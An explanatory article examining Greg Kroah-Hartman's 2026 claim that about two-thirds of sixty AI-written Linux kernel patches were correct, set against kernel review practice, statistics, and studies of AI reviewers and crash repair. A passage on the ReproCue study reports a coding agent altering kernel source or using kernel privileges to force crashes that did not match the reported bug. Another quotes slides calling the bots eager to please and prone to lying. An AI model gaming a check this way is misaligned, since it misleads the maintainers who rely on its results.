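# Kroah-Hartman's KubeCon Europe 2026 figure on correct AI-written Linux kernel patches

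## What Kroah-Hartman said, and how Linux accepts patches

In late March 2026 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, told the technology news site The Register about a small experiment with AI. He had typed what he called "a really stupid prompt", and the tool returned 60 problems with a fix for each. He said about a third of the fixes were wrong, though even those pointed to a "relatively real problem", and "two-thirds of the patches were right". The kernel is the central program of the Linux operating system, which controls the hardware and shares it among other programs. A patch is a proposed change to the kernel's source code, which the author sends to other developers with a written explanation.

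The working AI-written patches still needed "human cleanup, better changelogs, and integration work", according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), which reprinted long passages of the interview. People often repeat Kroah-Hartman's remark as though two-thirds of all AI-written kernel patches were correct and ready to use, which he did not report. A changelog explains what is wrong and why the patch fixes it. Integration means fitting the change into the current code alongside everybody else's work. The words about cleanup are the reporter's, so they are weaker evidence of what Kroah-Hartman said than the quoted sentence with the numbers. They do fit his later complaints in his slides for *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), where he grumbled that the bots "throw changelog text at you" and try to add too many comments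 to the code.

The "bots" are large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, including code, that write prose or code in response to a typed request. In the interview, Kroah-Hartman was most confident about one narrow use of them, fixing what he called "simple little error conditions", where a program requests something, such as a block of memory, and doesn't properly check whether it got it. The reporter paraphrased him as saying that AI could already produce dozens of usable patches for this kind of work. Kroah-Hartman also said that kernel developers were mostly using AI to review code, but that some patches now came from it too.

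He made two separate judgements about the 60 answers. The first was about real problems, meaning defects that exist in the code whether or not the proposed fix is any good. He said that even the failed third of the answers pointed to a "relatively" real problem. The second was about right fixes, meaning code changes that remove the defect without causing another. His fractions put these at about 40 of the 60. He gave no number for mergeable patches, which are right fixes that someone has also explained, tested and signed for, so that the developer in charge of that part of the kernel can accept them.

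### The interview and the conference

Willison (2026) names the interviewer as Steven J. Vaughan-Nichols. The conversation took place around KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe, a conference about Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across large numbers of machines. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which organises the event, had scheduled it in Amsterdam for 23 to 26 March 2026 (CNCF, 2025). Kroah-Hartman's remark has been widely repeated, but the evidence for its setting is limited. Of the accounts that quote the interview, the one that places the remarks at KubeCon is *Something happened a month ago, and the world switched* (2026), from AI Beat, a minor site. But other records put Kroah-Hartman in Amsterdam that week, and the timing fits, since Slashdot readers were discussing the interview on 28 March, two days after the conference closed.

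Kroah-Hartman's keynote at the conference was about the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a European Union law that obliges manufacturers to document the software in their products, keep it up to date and report its vulnerabilities. The list of recorded talks in cotalks.dev's *KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe 2026* (2026) gives its title as "The CRA and What it Means for Open Source Communities". According to Virtualization Review's *KubeCon 2026 EU Day 2 Recap* (2026), he compared the law's paperwork to the list of ingredients on food and went through the dates by which companies must comply. The recap's account of the speech includes nothing about AI-written code.

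A second interview from the same week does deal with AI. The video channel theCUBE (2026) recorded Kroah-Hartman with Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which works on the security of software whose source code anyone may read and reuse. The interview does not confirm the two-thirds figure, because Kroah-Hartman gave no count of right or wrong patches and did not mention the sixty. The only total he cited came from the AI company Anthropic, which had announced that it had found 500 bugs in various projects. He called such bugs "low hanging fruit" and described the method as pattern matching, in which the tool takes a bug that someone has already fixed and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Robinson added that some of the bugs reported this way had already been fixed, because a model learns from a snapshot of the code, and Kroah-Hartman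 agreed.

SiliconANGLE's write-up of that video, *AI-generated bug reports are turning into a nightmare for open-source maintainers* (2026), also has no figure for patches. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* (2026), an article about Robinson's views, reports second-hand and without a quotation that Kroah-Hartman found only four of 30 vulnerabilities flagged by a leading AI model to be legitimate. That count covers reports of security flaws, whereas the sixty were problems with fixes attached. If it is accurate, it must describe another test, since 26 bad findings in 30 is hard to reconcile with sixty that were nearly all "relatively real". The two-thirds figure therefore rests on one spoken sentence in one interview. Slashdot and PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs* quote that sentence in the same words, which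 is good evidence that he said it, but they are not independent reports of the experiment.

### Who he is, and how a patch travels

Kroah-Hartman is well placed to judge a kernel patch. The biography for his conference talk *LLMs and the kernel security process* (Kroah-Hartman, 2026) describes him as a Fellow at the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that employs him. He is responsible for the stable kernel releases and sits on the kernel's security team. He is also a maintainer, which means he decides which patches enter certain parts of the kernel. These include the code for USB devices and the "driver core", the common code beneath all drivers, the programs that operate hardware. Judging whether a small fix is right is part of his job, but his assessment is still one person's judgement of output he had asked for himself.

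The route a patch takes into the kernel helps show what "right" leaves out. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes the stages. In the first public stage, the author emails the patch to a mailing list, where other developers read it and reply with objections. Most parts of the kernel have their own list. By March 2026, Sashiko, an LLM system that came out of Google and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, was also reviewing patches on the kernel lists.

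*Submitting patches*, the guide for authors in the Linux kernel documentation, tells them to first convince the reviewer that there is a problem worth fixing. They must describe its effect on users, even if it was found only by reading the source, and then explain plainly what the change does. Each patch should solve one problem and needs its own explanation. The guide also tells authors not to send more than 15 patches at once to the main lists, so the sixty patches from the tool would have needed at least four batches.

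The explanation ends with a line beginning "Signed-off-by", in which a named person certifies that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. The Linux kernel documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* reserves this line for humans and makes the person who submits the patch responsible for reviewing all the code that the AI wrote.

If the reviewers are satisfied, the maintainer of that part of the kernel takes the patch into their own copy of the source code, called a tree. From there it goes into linux-next, a shared test version where developers can see whether it clashes with other pending changes. Finally, the maintainer asks Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, to pull the collected patches into the mainline kernel, the version from which all others derive. Only Torvalds can merge patches into mainline, but he selects few of them himself. For one older release,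 he chose 112 of more than 9,500 patches. For the rest he relied on the maintainers, who in turn rely on the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this a chain of trust, and it explains why they care so much about who vouches for a patch.

A new mainline version of Linux comes out every two or three months. Torvalds accepts new features during a "merge window" of about two weeks, and for the following six to ten weeks developers are supposed to send only fixes. A small bug fix, like those Kroah-Hartman had in mind, can therefore be accepted faster than a new feature. According to the documentation, minor fixes can go through quickly, while large or disputed changes may take years.

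Most people never run mainline. They run a stable kernel, which is a released version that receives only fixes, or a product built on one. Kroah-Hartman decides what goes into the stable kernels, and a fix normally has to be in mainline before he can include it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases* required a fix to be "obviously correct and tested", to run to no more than 100 lines, and to address "a real bug that bothers people". It explicitly excluded changes justified on the grounds that something could be a problem. A correct fix for a "relatively real problem" might well fail that test. In a later episode of the OpenSSF podcast, Kroah-Hartman said that about 35 fixes a day normally go into the stable kernels, so 40 correct fixes would be little more than a day's worth.

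### The private route for security bugs

Kroah-Hartman's view of AI comes largely from watching how the kernel handles bugs that an attacker could exploit. Security reports go to a private email list that only a small group of security officers can read. The officers check the report, bring in the maintainer of the affected code and help to work out a fix. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* reserves the list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, though most of the bugs reported there turn out to be ordinary ones. The fix is usually released in public like any other. Kroah-Hartman told OpenSSF that the team generally posts it as a plain bug fix, without announcing that it relates to security.

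Kroah-Hartman encouraged people reporting to this list to attach a patch, even a wrong one. "I'd much rather have a broken patch", he said, because it shows which area of the code the reporter suspects and gives the maintainer somewhere to start. That helps to explain the tone of his remark about the sixty. A wrong patch can save an expert some searching, but it is useless, and may be harmful, to someone who wants to apply it without further work.

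The team has since written this preference into its rules. In May 2026 the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted Willy Tarreau's *Documentation* patch series (2026), which added minimum requirements for AI-assisted reports. Under the current text, reporters should ask their AI tool for a fix and test it before sending anything. They should also treat any bug they found with AI as already public, since several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. These rules were not in force when Kroah-Hartman spoke in March.

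### From AI slop to real reports

For most of 2025, Kroah-Hartman's public comments on AI bug-hunting were scathing. Posting as gregkh on the kernel developers' social network, he complained that a "security bug" report was totally false because the AI tool could not make sense of C, the language most of the kernel is written in. He wrote that several such reports were arriving every week, and that the senders had not even tested whether their proposed changes did anything. Maintainers call AI-written reports or patches that are plainly wrong or worthless "AI slop".

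By late 2025 the flow had slowed. In a post quoted in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman said the kernel was getting about one hallucinated report a week, describing a flaw the AI had made up. He thought this was probably not bad compared with other projects. It was also few compared with the 13 CVEs (public identification numbers for known security flaws) that the kernel was assigning each day, a figure he had given in a reply to the earlier complaint. The full post (gregkh) also describes an exception. Someone had recently used an AI tool to find a real security bug, confirmed it was real before reporting it, and supplied a patch.

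In March 2026 he told The Register, in the passage that Willison quotes, that the slop had been "kind of funny" and had not really worried the team. Then, he said, "something happened a month ago, and the world switched", and the AI-made reports became good and real. He told theCUBE the same thing that week, again dating the change to a month earlier, which would be late February. In the later OpenSSF podcast he spoke of about two months. He also said every open source security team was seeing the change, and on the podcast he named the data-transfer tool curl and the HAProxy web software among the projects affected.

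"Nobody seems to know why", PC Gamer quotes Kroah-Hartman as saying. He guessed that either many of the tools had improved or more people had started to look. Better tools would help anyone who typed a careless prompt, as he did in his experiment. More people looking would increase the number of real reports without making the average LLM answer any better. The reports reaching the team could also improve simply because the newcomers checked their findings first, as the sender of the good report in 2025 had done. The team sees only what people choose to send, so it cannot tell from those reports which explanation is right.

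The sudden change is also less well documented than the slop that came before it. For 2025 there are dated posts with rough weekly rates. For early 2026 there is Kroah-Hartman's impression, supported by informal conversations with security people at other projects. There is no count of how many AI reports arrived or how many were real. He probably didn't imagine the change, since so many teams noticed it at once. But other people sent in those reports, after whatever checking they had done. The sixty fixes came straight from a tool at his request, so we can't infer from the better reports how many of the fixes were right.

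On the podcast, he said he had run security bugs that people had reported to the team through an LLM on his own machine to get a "dumb, stupid patch" for each. This "kind of works" about two-thirds of the time, he said. That fraction is similar to the March figure, but it isn't a repeat of that result, because people had already reported the bugs and the LLM didn't have to find them. A few of these patches had been merged, which he found both sad and funny.

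## How the sixty patches were counted

Kroah-Hartman judged about 40 of the 60 patches correct. The 60 were everything an AI tool returned for one prompt typed by one expert. The share of a tool's output that is correct is called its precision.

Neither number includes patches that other people sent to the kernel. We can't tell from the sixty whether the share of correct fixes among those patches is higher or lower than two-thirds. It could be higher if developers running the same tool throw away the fixes that look wrong before sending the rest, or lower if they send everything, including changes to code they don't understand.

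Precision also leaves out any defects the tool missed. Sixty findings would be a large share of 70 defects but a tiny share of 5,000, and the two-thirds figure would be the same in both cases.

The figure of 40 correct patches is approximate, calculated as two-thirds of 60. Kroah-Hartman never said "40" himself. He was speaking in round fractions, and "two-thirds" could also describe 38 or 42 correct fixes.

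### What is missing from the accounts

The passages that Slashdot reprinted don't give enough detail for another developer to repeat the experiment. They omit the model, the full prompt and the code that the tool searched (presumably kernel code, judging from the context). They also omit what counted as "right", who checked the patches, and whether anyone published them. Such gaps are normal in an anecdote told to a journalist, but each one affects how far the figure can be generalized.

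It matters which model wrote the sixty patches because Kroah-Hartman was trying several tools at the time. He told OpenSSF that he had run "a bunch of these" over the previous couple of months and that "some of them are good", which suggests that others were not. He also spoke well of models that run on his own machine. The sixty could have come from a large commercial model or a much smaller local one, and we could learn little about one from the other's success rate.

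If he made several runs, his reason for describing this one also matters. People tend to retell results that surprised them. If this was his best run, two-thirds would overstate what the tools usually did. But he may have chosen it because the prompt was so careless, and a better prompt might have produced a better result.

The choice of code could matter just as much, because some parts of the kernel are far easier to improve than others. Kroah-Hartman puts the kernel at 40 million lines, of which a laptop runs two or three million. One of the easier parts is drivers/staging, a directory he maintains for drivers that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. Linux Pro Magazine's *The Linux Kernel Dev Staging Area Now Rejects AI-Generated Patches* (2026) quotes him describing its "low-hanging fruit", simple cleanups suitable for new developers. Writing correct patches with an AI tool would probably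 be easier there than in the core memory code, which specialists have been refining for decades. There is no sign that the sixty patches came from staging.

It is unclear from the interview how the patches were judged to be "right". A reviewer can read a patch and find it convincing, check that the kernel still compiles and starts, or reproduce the original failure and confirm that the patch stops it. The last test is the strictest, and it is hard to carry out for the error-handling fixes that Kroah-Hartman thought AI did best, because the changed lines run only when something has already gone wrong, such as the machine running out of memory. A developer could use the patched kernel for months without running those lines. My best guess is that a reviewer judged the patches by reading them.

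He told the story in the first person, so he probably did the checking himself. If so, we don't know how often a second maintainer would have disagreed. If just five of the fixes he accepted were wrong, the share of correct patches would fall to 35 of 60, or 58%. If five that he rejected were acceptable, it would rise to 45 of 60, or 75%. Other developers could check his judgments if the patches were published.

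Kroah-Hartman's August 2026 slides include a short description that is more useful than this one. In four lines, he summarised a case study by an unnamed "someone": 200 targets, $10,000 in model costs, three days of running time with 11 sessions at once, and 108 verified critical findings. That works out to about $93 per verified finding. The precision is unknown because the slide omits how many findings failed verification. A tool that produced 108 good findings out of 120 would be excellent, but 108 out of 2,000 would mean a lot of wasted checking.

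### How little a prompt can contain

The same slides include a command for fixing a problem, and its entire prompt is "Fix this code". The rest of the command lets the tool act without approval and saves its output to a file. The program is named "llm" in the command, so the model can't be identified from that either. The command also appears in the slides for an earlier 2026 talk by Kroah-Hartman, *Linux in the Land of LLMs*.

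Nothing identifies "Fix this code" as the prompt behind the sixty patches. In the interview, Kroah-Hartman gave the wording only as "Give me this", clearly a stand-in for what he typed. But "Fix this code" shows how minimal a prompt can be. It doesn't define a defect, set a standard for the fix, ask for a test or tell the tool to leave out doubtful cases. It also implies that the code needs fixing. Kroah-Hartman warned in the slides that the bots "want to please you", and a tool with that tendency may well change code that isn't broken.

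His example of a prompt for finding vulnerabilities is more demanding. In it, the model is told that it is taking part in a "CTF" (capture the flag, a hacking contest) and asked to report the most serious vulnerability it finds. A request for the single best finding would probably produce a higher share of correct answers than a request for everything, because the tool can drop its weaker candidates. The two-thirds rate therefore reflects the prompt as much as the tool. If Kroah-Hartman had asked for the ten fixes most likely to be right, he might have got a higher percentage of correct patches but far fewer useful ones.

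### How much could be luck

Suppose we set the missing details aside and treat the sixty as independent tries by a tool with some fixed long-run success rate. Even then, 40 right out of 60 wouldn't show that the long-run rate is exactly two-thirds, just as 40 heads in 60 tosses wouldn't reveal the exact bias of a coin. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval. For an observed share p in n tries, its two ends are

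(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 40/60 and n = 60, this comes to 0.657 ± 0.116, or about 54% to 77% right.

The interval contains the long-run rates under which a result of 40 out of 60 would be unsurprising. A tool that was right 54% of the time would average about 32 correct fixes in 60, so 40 would be near the top of the range that chance would usually produce. At 77%, the average would be about 46, and 40 would be near the bottom of that range. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.

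Rounding widens the range a little. If the real count was 38, the interval would be about 51% to 74%, and if it was 42, about 57% to 80%.

The assumption that the sixty patches were independent is also doubtful. An LLM searching for a familiar mistake may find it in several places and propose nearly the same change each time, so those fixes would be all right or all wrong. In an extreme case, the sixty would consist of 15 groups of four near-identical fixes, with ten groups right and five wrong. The total would still be 40 out of 60, but there would be only 15 independent results, and the interval would widen to about 42% to 85%. Without seeing the patches, nobody can tell how much repetition there was.

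More importantly, the interval covers only chance variation, not bias from a generous judge, easy code or a story chosen because it was striking. Checking 6,000 fixes from the same directory with the same prompt would shrink the interval to a couple of percentage points, but the result would be no better as an estimate of the rate for AI patches in general.

Estimating the share of AI-written kernel patches that are correct would require a random sample. Someone could list the AI-written patches sent to the kernel's mailing lists over several months, select some at random, and have maintainers judge them by a written standard. Kroah-Hartman's sixty patches were not a random sample, because one tool produced all of them on one occasion.

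Repeating his prompt might not have produced the same sixty patches. In a May 2026 email to a kernel mailing list, *Re: Stop false review statements*, a developer working on Sashiko, the AI patch reviewer, wrote that with LLMs "nothing is reproducible in a strict sense". Results will differ even if the model, the prompts and the surrounding software stay the same. The developer was discussing patch review, but the cause he gave, the randomness in how LLMs produce text, applies equally to writing patches. It would have taken several runs to show how much the success rate varies.

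### His later estimates

Kroah-Hartman kept giving error rates through the summer, though they may not be comparable with one another. In the August slides, under the heading "The bots lie", he wrote that the "best" models are "still wrong ¼ the time", citing one of his own mailing-list messages, dated 14 July 2026 in its address. That would make 75% of the answers right, which looks like an improvement on March.

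On 3 August, however, he gave a gloomier figure in a notice restricting AI-written patches to drivers/staging. He announced it on social media (gregkh, 2026), where a reply quotes the passage. He wrote that LLMs had become very good at finding suspected security issues, but that "at least 1/3 of the results" were "flat out wrong or harmful", even with the best current and next-generation tools. That means at most 67% were right.

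Both 75% and 67% fall inside the March experiment's interval of 54% to 77%. But the August figure is only an upper limit, so a true rate well below 54% would also be consistent with it. He used both estimates in the same month, and it seems unlikely that he thought the tools had got worse between them.

More likely, he was counting different things. In March he counted fixes. The slide is about how often models are wrong, but it doesn't specify their task, so a wrong answer could be a bad fix, an imaginary bug or a false statement about the code. The staging notice refers to "results" in a passage about suspected security issues. A report on the Russian site linux.org.ru, *В drivers/staging ядра Linux перестанут принимать созданные LLM патчи* (2026), takes this to mean that at least a third of the problems found are mistaken or lead to harmful changes. On that reading, the third includes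 false alarms, which were almost absent from his account of the sixty.

Quite different tools can therefore have the same headline figure. Suppose a fifth of a tool's findings are false alarms and a sixth of its fixes for the real problems are bad. Exactly a third of its results are then wrong, as in March, but a maintainer would spend much more time chasing bugs that don't exist.

The podcast's two-thirds figure doesn't belong in this sequence either, because it was for bugs that people had already reported. The episode list for OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* gives a release date of 30 June 2026, but Kroah-Hartman was probably speaking in the spring, since he described the late-February change in AI reports as a month or two old.

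*Linux in the Land of LLMs* contains his most optimistic line, that open models running locally "will find/fix almost all issues", though he gave no numbers to support it. The claim is compatible with a one-third error rate, because a tool could find and fix nearly every bug in a program while also proposing many wrong changes.

By the autumn, people who had watched Kroah-Hartman's talks were quoting a worse figure. On his social media account, Greg K-H, he reposted a summary of what appear to be his September slides, which said the best models are "still wrong half the time". The wording closely matches the August slide, so either he had changed the fraction or the listener had misremembered it. He also reposted another viewer's notes on a video of him speaking, which include the line "New code is 50% wrong". That line seems to refer to code written from scratch rather than fixes for small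 errors. The same notes say that most of a batch of 79 claimed vulnerabilities were bogus or already patched, and that the few real ones took him an hour to fix.

Other people wrote these summaries, and sharing a post doesn't mean vouching for every number in it, so they deserve less weight than his own slides and notice. If the one-half figure is accurate, it falls just below the March interval, but that wouldn't prove a decline, because a second sample would have its own margin of error. For 30 correct fixes out of 60, the interval is about 38% to 62%, which overlaps with the March interval. If the true rate had not changed, two samples of 60 would still differ by ten or more correct fixes roughly 6% of the time.

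We can't do this calculation properly for his later estimates, because he gave no sample size with any of them. If he had checked 60 fixes in March and 60 in July, the apparent improvement would be a rise from 40 right to 45, and a gap of that size would appear by luck nearly a third of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise from 67% to 75%, he would have needed to check about 460 fixes each month, all chosen and judged in the same way.

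## Finding a real problem and writing a right fix

Kroah-Hartman judged the sixty answers in two ways, by whether the tool had found a real problem and by whether it had written a right fix. Put in a table, the remarks that PC Gamer quotes look like this:

| What the tool reported | Right fix | Wrong fix |
|---|---|---|
| A real, or "relatively real", problem | about 40 | about 20 |
| A false alarm | impossible | few or none |

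A tool's overall success rate is the share of its findings that are real problems, multiplied by the share of those problems it fixes correctly. For the sixty patches, that is roughly 100% times 67%.

Research on AI and the kernel mostly measures one of these shares at a time. The figures for Sashiko, the AI patch reviewer, cover its findings. Studies of automatic repair usually give the tool a bug already known to be real, so they test only the fixing.

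### How a fix can stop a crash and still be wrong

Most of the repair studies use crashes found by syzbot, a Google service that continuously sends the kernel unusual requests and reports whatever makes it fail. For many crashes, syzbot also supplies a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash again. A wrong fix can pass the obvious test, which is to run the reproducer on the patched kernel and see whether it still crashes.

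A patch can be wrong because it hides the symptom instead of fixing the mistake. A crash report shows where the kernel failed, which may be some distance from the mistake. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (Bai and Zhang, 2026) describes a warning that appeared in kcov, the part of the kernel that records which code a test has run. The mistake was in the code for NFC, a short-range radio, which left a loop without stopping the recording. The accepted fix added the one missing line. Deleting the warning from kcov would have silenced the report and left the mistake in place. Among 4,986 fixes that Bai and Zhang could analyse, only 3.1% were confined to the function where the crash appeared, although 77.5% stayed within the same file.

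Other wrong fixes break a rule that the author didn't know about, such as the order in which locks must be taken. A lock stops two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once. If one part takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each can end up holding one lock and waiting forever for the other. A patch that adds a lock may fix the reported crash but create a freeze that the reproducer never triggers. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how kernel developers handle bugs, describes a real case in which two routes through the same code took two locks in opposite orders. A developer had to know about both routes to see the conflict.

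Human developers make such mistakes too. The kernel counts how many users an object has and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. In one networking component, a developer fixed a syzbot crash by raising the count on an object while the code was using it. Some connections had no such object, so the fix needed correcting. At least 4.1% of the fixes collected for the survey repaired an earlier fix in the same collection. Maintainers had reviewed and accepted all of those earlier fixes.

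A wrong change can also go unnoticed for years. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated rule, with no LLM involved, that converted seven LED drivers to a newer interface that cleans up when a device is removed. In four of the drivers, the cleanup depended on the wrong device, so the kernel could go on using memory it had already freed. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of bug, called a use-after-free. All seven drivers compiled, and the bug stayed in the mainline kernel for more than four years.

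The length of a patch is a poor measure of how hard it was to get right. Bai and Zhang describe a fix for the HFS+ file system that began as 76 lines across three files and ended as two lines setting two initial values. Developers needed five versions, 32 review messages and 1,166 days to settle on the final patch, and most of the difficulty was in understanding how the file system sets up its data. An LLM could write those two lines in seconds once it had worked out that they were the right fix.

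### How often Sashiko's findings are real

Sashiko does far more work to produce a finding than Kroah-Hartman's "really stupid prompt" did. According to the project's own documentation page, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, it examines each patch in seven passes, including one for memory errors and another for locking mistakes. Later stages merge duplicate concerns, check each one against the arguments for dismissing it, and try to filter out false alarms. The last stage writes the review as an email.

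The most often quoted figure for Sashiko, that it finds 53% of bugs, comes from the project itself. Gushchin (2026), the Google engineer behind the system, reported it in his announcement, *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko was tested on 1,000 recent kernel bugs, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Gushchin selected the bugs by their "Fixes:" tags, which developers use to name the earlier patch that introduced a bug. The documentation page gives the same result as 53.6%.

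This is the share of known bugs that the tool caught, or recall. It shouldn't be compared with Kroah-Hartman's two-thirds, which measures precision. If a set of patches contains 100 bugs and a reviewer raises 62 concerns, 53 of them real, the reviewer's recall is 53% and its precision is about 85%. A reviewer that raised only ten concerns, all real, would have perfect precision but a recall of 10%.

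Sashiko's developers argue that 53% is already better than human review in a sense, because human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs. But the way Gushchin chose the bugs excluded any that a reviewer caught before the patch went in. The test shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss. It can't show whether Sashiko or human reviewers find more overall, since nobody has counted how many bugs Sashiko would miss among those that people catch.

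The announcement may also help explain why AI reports improved so suddenly in early 2026, which puzzled Kroah-Hartman. Gushchin wrote that Sashiko's score had been in the low 30s "a couple of months ago", and he credited the rise to better models, prompts and review procedure. So at least one tool improved in the months when Kroah-Hartman noticed the change, though more people may also have started looking.

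The project has less evidence on false alarms. Every patch in Gushchin's test was known to contain a bug, so the test wasn't designed to measure how often Sashiko objects to good code. He said measuring this was "much harder" and asked for a vetted set of faultless patches to test against. After reading some of the reviews, he judged that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes raised trivial points. The documentation page puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and describes most of these false positives as a grey zone.

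Figures from the 2026 Linux storage and memory summit fit that estimate. Across 1,500 email threads, about 85% of findings were true positives and 10% were false positives, with about 5% in neither group. On severe issues, Sashiko's accuracy was almost 97%. If these numbers are right, Sashiko's findings are more reliable than Kroah-Hartman's fixes were, and perhaps a little less reliable than his findings. The second comparison is uncertain because "relatively real" is a generous standard.

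The hit rate also depends on whether it counts whole reviews or single comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, describes a dispute about this among the memory-management developers. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko a mandatory part of their work, cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes replied that the rate was per review, so the rate per comment must be worse. Suppose ten reviews contain three comments each, and six of the reviews have one good comment while the other four have none. The hit rate is 60% per review but only 20% per comment, and a maintainer has to read all 30 comments to find the six good ones.

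Maintainers' opinions of Sashiko's false-positive rate varied by subsystem, and perhaps over time. In March, Stoakes wrote in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that the rate needed to come down "a fair bit" before Sashiko started emailing reviews to the memory-management developers. In April, pbonzini (2026) wrote in *Everyone insane or what?*, a comment on the news site LWN, that most developers he had exchanged views with found the rate acceptable. Sashiko had found six things worth changing in his own recent patch series. He added that human reviewers raise false positives as well, but "we just call them questions". By May, the developers of the ext4 file system had tried sending the reviews only to the patch author and the maintainer. One of them, Ted Ts'o, wrote in *Re: Stop false review statements* that people were satisfied with the false-positive rate.

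### Proving a finding by triggering the bug

A stricter check on a finding is to reproduce the bug. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, built ReproCue, which tries to do this automatically. Given a written report from Sashiko, ReproCue builds a suitable kernel. One AI agent writes a program meant to trigger the reported failure, and another adjusts the kernel and the virtual machine. Both follow steps that the system learned by reproducing old bugs.

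The researchers ran ReproCue on 100 recent patches that Sashiko had flagged. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model, ReproCue crashed the kernel in 52 cases, and 49 of those crashes matched Sashiko's report. With Qwen-3.8-Flash, it produced 42 matching crashes. The DeepSeek runs took a little over an hour and cost about 21 cents per report.

At least 49 of the 100 reports therefore described a failure that can happen. The true number may be much higher, because ReproCue would miss bugs that need hardware a virtual machine can't imitate and bugs that corrupt data or slow the machine down without crashing it. The result is compatible with the 85% from the summit but doesn't confirm it.

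The researchers then sent the 49 programs to the kernel mailing lists. Maintainers answered 35 times and confirmed the bug in 34 cases, or 69% of the 49. Wu and colleagues sampled ordinary Sashiko emails and found that 21.2% received a reply and 9.3% led to a confirmed bug. Nearly four in five of those emails got no answer, so the 9.3% figure doesn't mean that the other reports were wrong. The researchers also sent programs only for bugs they had already triggered, which removed the false alarms beforehand, so the rise from 9% to 69% doesn't measure what a test program adds to a report.

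Their paper also cites an evaluation of 48 review threads in which 16 reviews, or a third, were incorrect. Those results come from a different review bot, which handles patches for BPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel. The accuracy of one AI reviewer is therefore a poor guide to another's.

Even a crash doesn't always prove the reported bug. The researchers gave the same reports to Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same DeepSeek model. It produced 24 crashes, but only 13 matched the report, so counting every crash would have nearly doubled its score. In eight of the 24, the agent had altered the kernel's source or used kernel-level privileges to force a failure.

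Test programs also help check fixes. In two cases, ReproCue showed that a bug remained in a newer version of the code after someone had tried to fix it.

### Repairing known crashes

The repair studies report much lower success rates than Kroah-Hartman did. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested AI repair on 143 memory bugs that syzbot had found. Their test system, RGym, applied each AI-written patch, compiled the kernel and ran the reproducer on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. About a third of the reproducers don't trigger their crash every time, so a single machine can easily miss a bad patch. The earlier kGym system, which used a single machine, had reported a success rate of 5.38%, which fell to 1.4% in the stricter test.

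With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the main RGym repair agent stopped the crash for 21.67% of the bugs on the first attempt. With the newer GPT-5 Thinking, the rate was 43.36%. It rose to 68.53% when the researchers counted a bug as solved if any of their setups solved it. That rate is similar to Kroah-Hartman's figure, but it combines the best results of several attempts and requires only that the crash stop.

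The researchers then picked 31 of the GPT-4o patches at random and checked by hand whether they did more than stop the crash. They called 10 plausible, meaning they worked the same way as the developer's fix. They called another 7 helpful because they changed the correct functions, though they didn't deal with the cause. The remaining 14 were wrong and had little or nothing in common with the real fix. So only about a third of the patches looked right, although all 31 had stopped the crash. The researchers cautioned that they couldn't be sure even the plausible patches were fully correct.

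GPT-4o is long out of date, so these rates are mainly of historical interest. But a crash test can still make a model look about three times as good as it is. Of the main agent's 26 hand-checked patches, 8 were plausible. Applying that share to its 21.67% pass rate gives plausible fixes for only about 7% of the bugs.

Bai and colleagues reached a similar figure with newer models in their September 2026 survey. They ran 13 repair setups, 11 of which had to find the fault themselves, on 80 syzbot crashes. Two AI models judged whether each patch addressed the same root cause as the developers' merged fix, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

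The best setup, a specialised repair agent called CrashFixer, fixed 5 of the 80, or about 6%. An agent using Codex 5.6 fixed 4, and one using Claude Fable 5 fixed 3. Both models were recent, so old technology alone can't explain the low scores. The paper describes the repair method for the other setups, but its results table doesn't list their main model. With a GPT-4o-mini base, those setups fixed 0 or 1.

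Finding the right place in the code was much easier. The 11 setups changed at least one correct file in 55% to 66% of cases. The researchers also ran two versions of kGym's basic repair method. The one given the correct files fixed none of the 80, and the one also given the exact functions fixed two. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is writing the fix. I think that's probably right, but the comparison is imperfect because they didn't give the locations to the stronger agents.

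These numbers probably understate what the tools could do, because the researchers couldn't let the agents compile their patches and rerun the crash, which several of the methods rely on to improve a first attempt. They wrote that the 6% was "not a ceiling on capability". Chance could also have affected the result. The 95% Wilson interval for 5 out of 80 runs from about 3% to 14%, but even 14% is far below two-thirds.

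Better guidance can make a large difference. In a smaller experiment, Bai and Zhang gave a Claude coding agent six recent syzbot bugs, along with the first patch that a human developer had tried for each. The agent fixed one bug without further help, and four when it also had information about similar past bugs and what reviewers had said about them. When Bai and Zhang added advice from a small model trained on past patch revisions, it fixed five, but with advice from a different small model trained in the same way, it fixed only three. Six bugs are too few to rank the methods, but the coding model was the same each time, so a low score for an AI model may partly reflect the guidance it was given.

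### Updating drivers with current models

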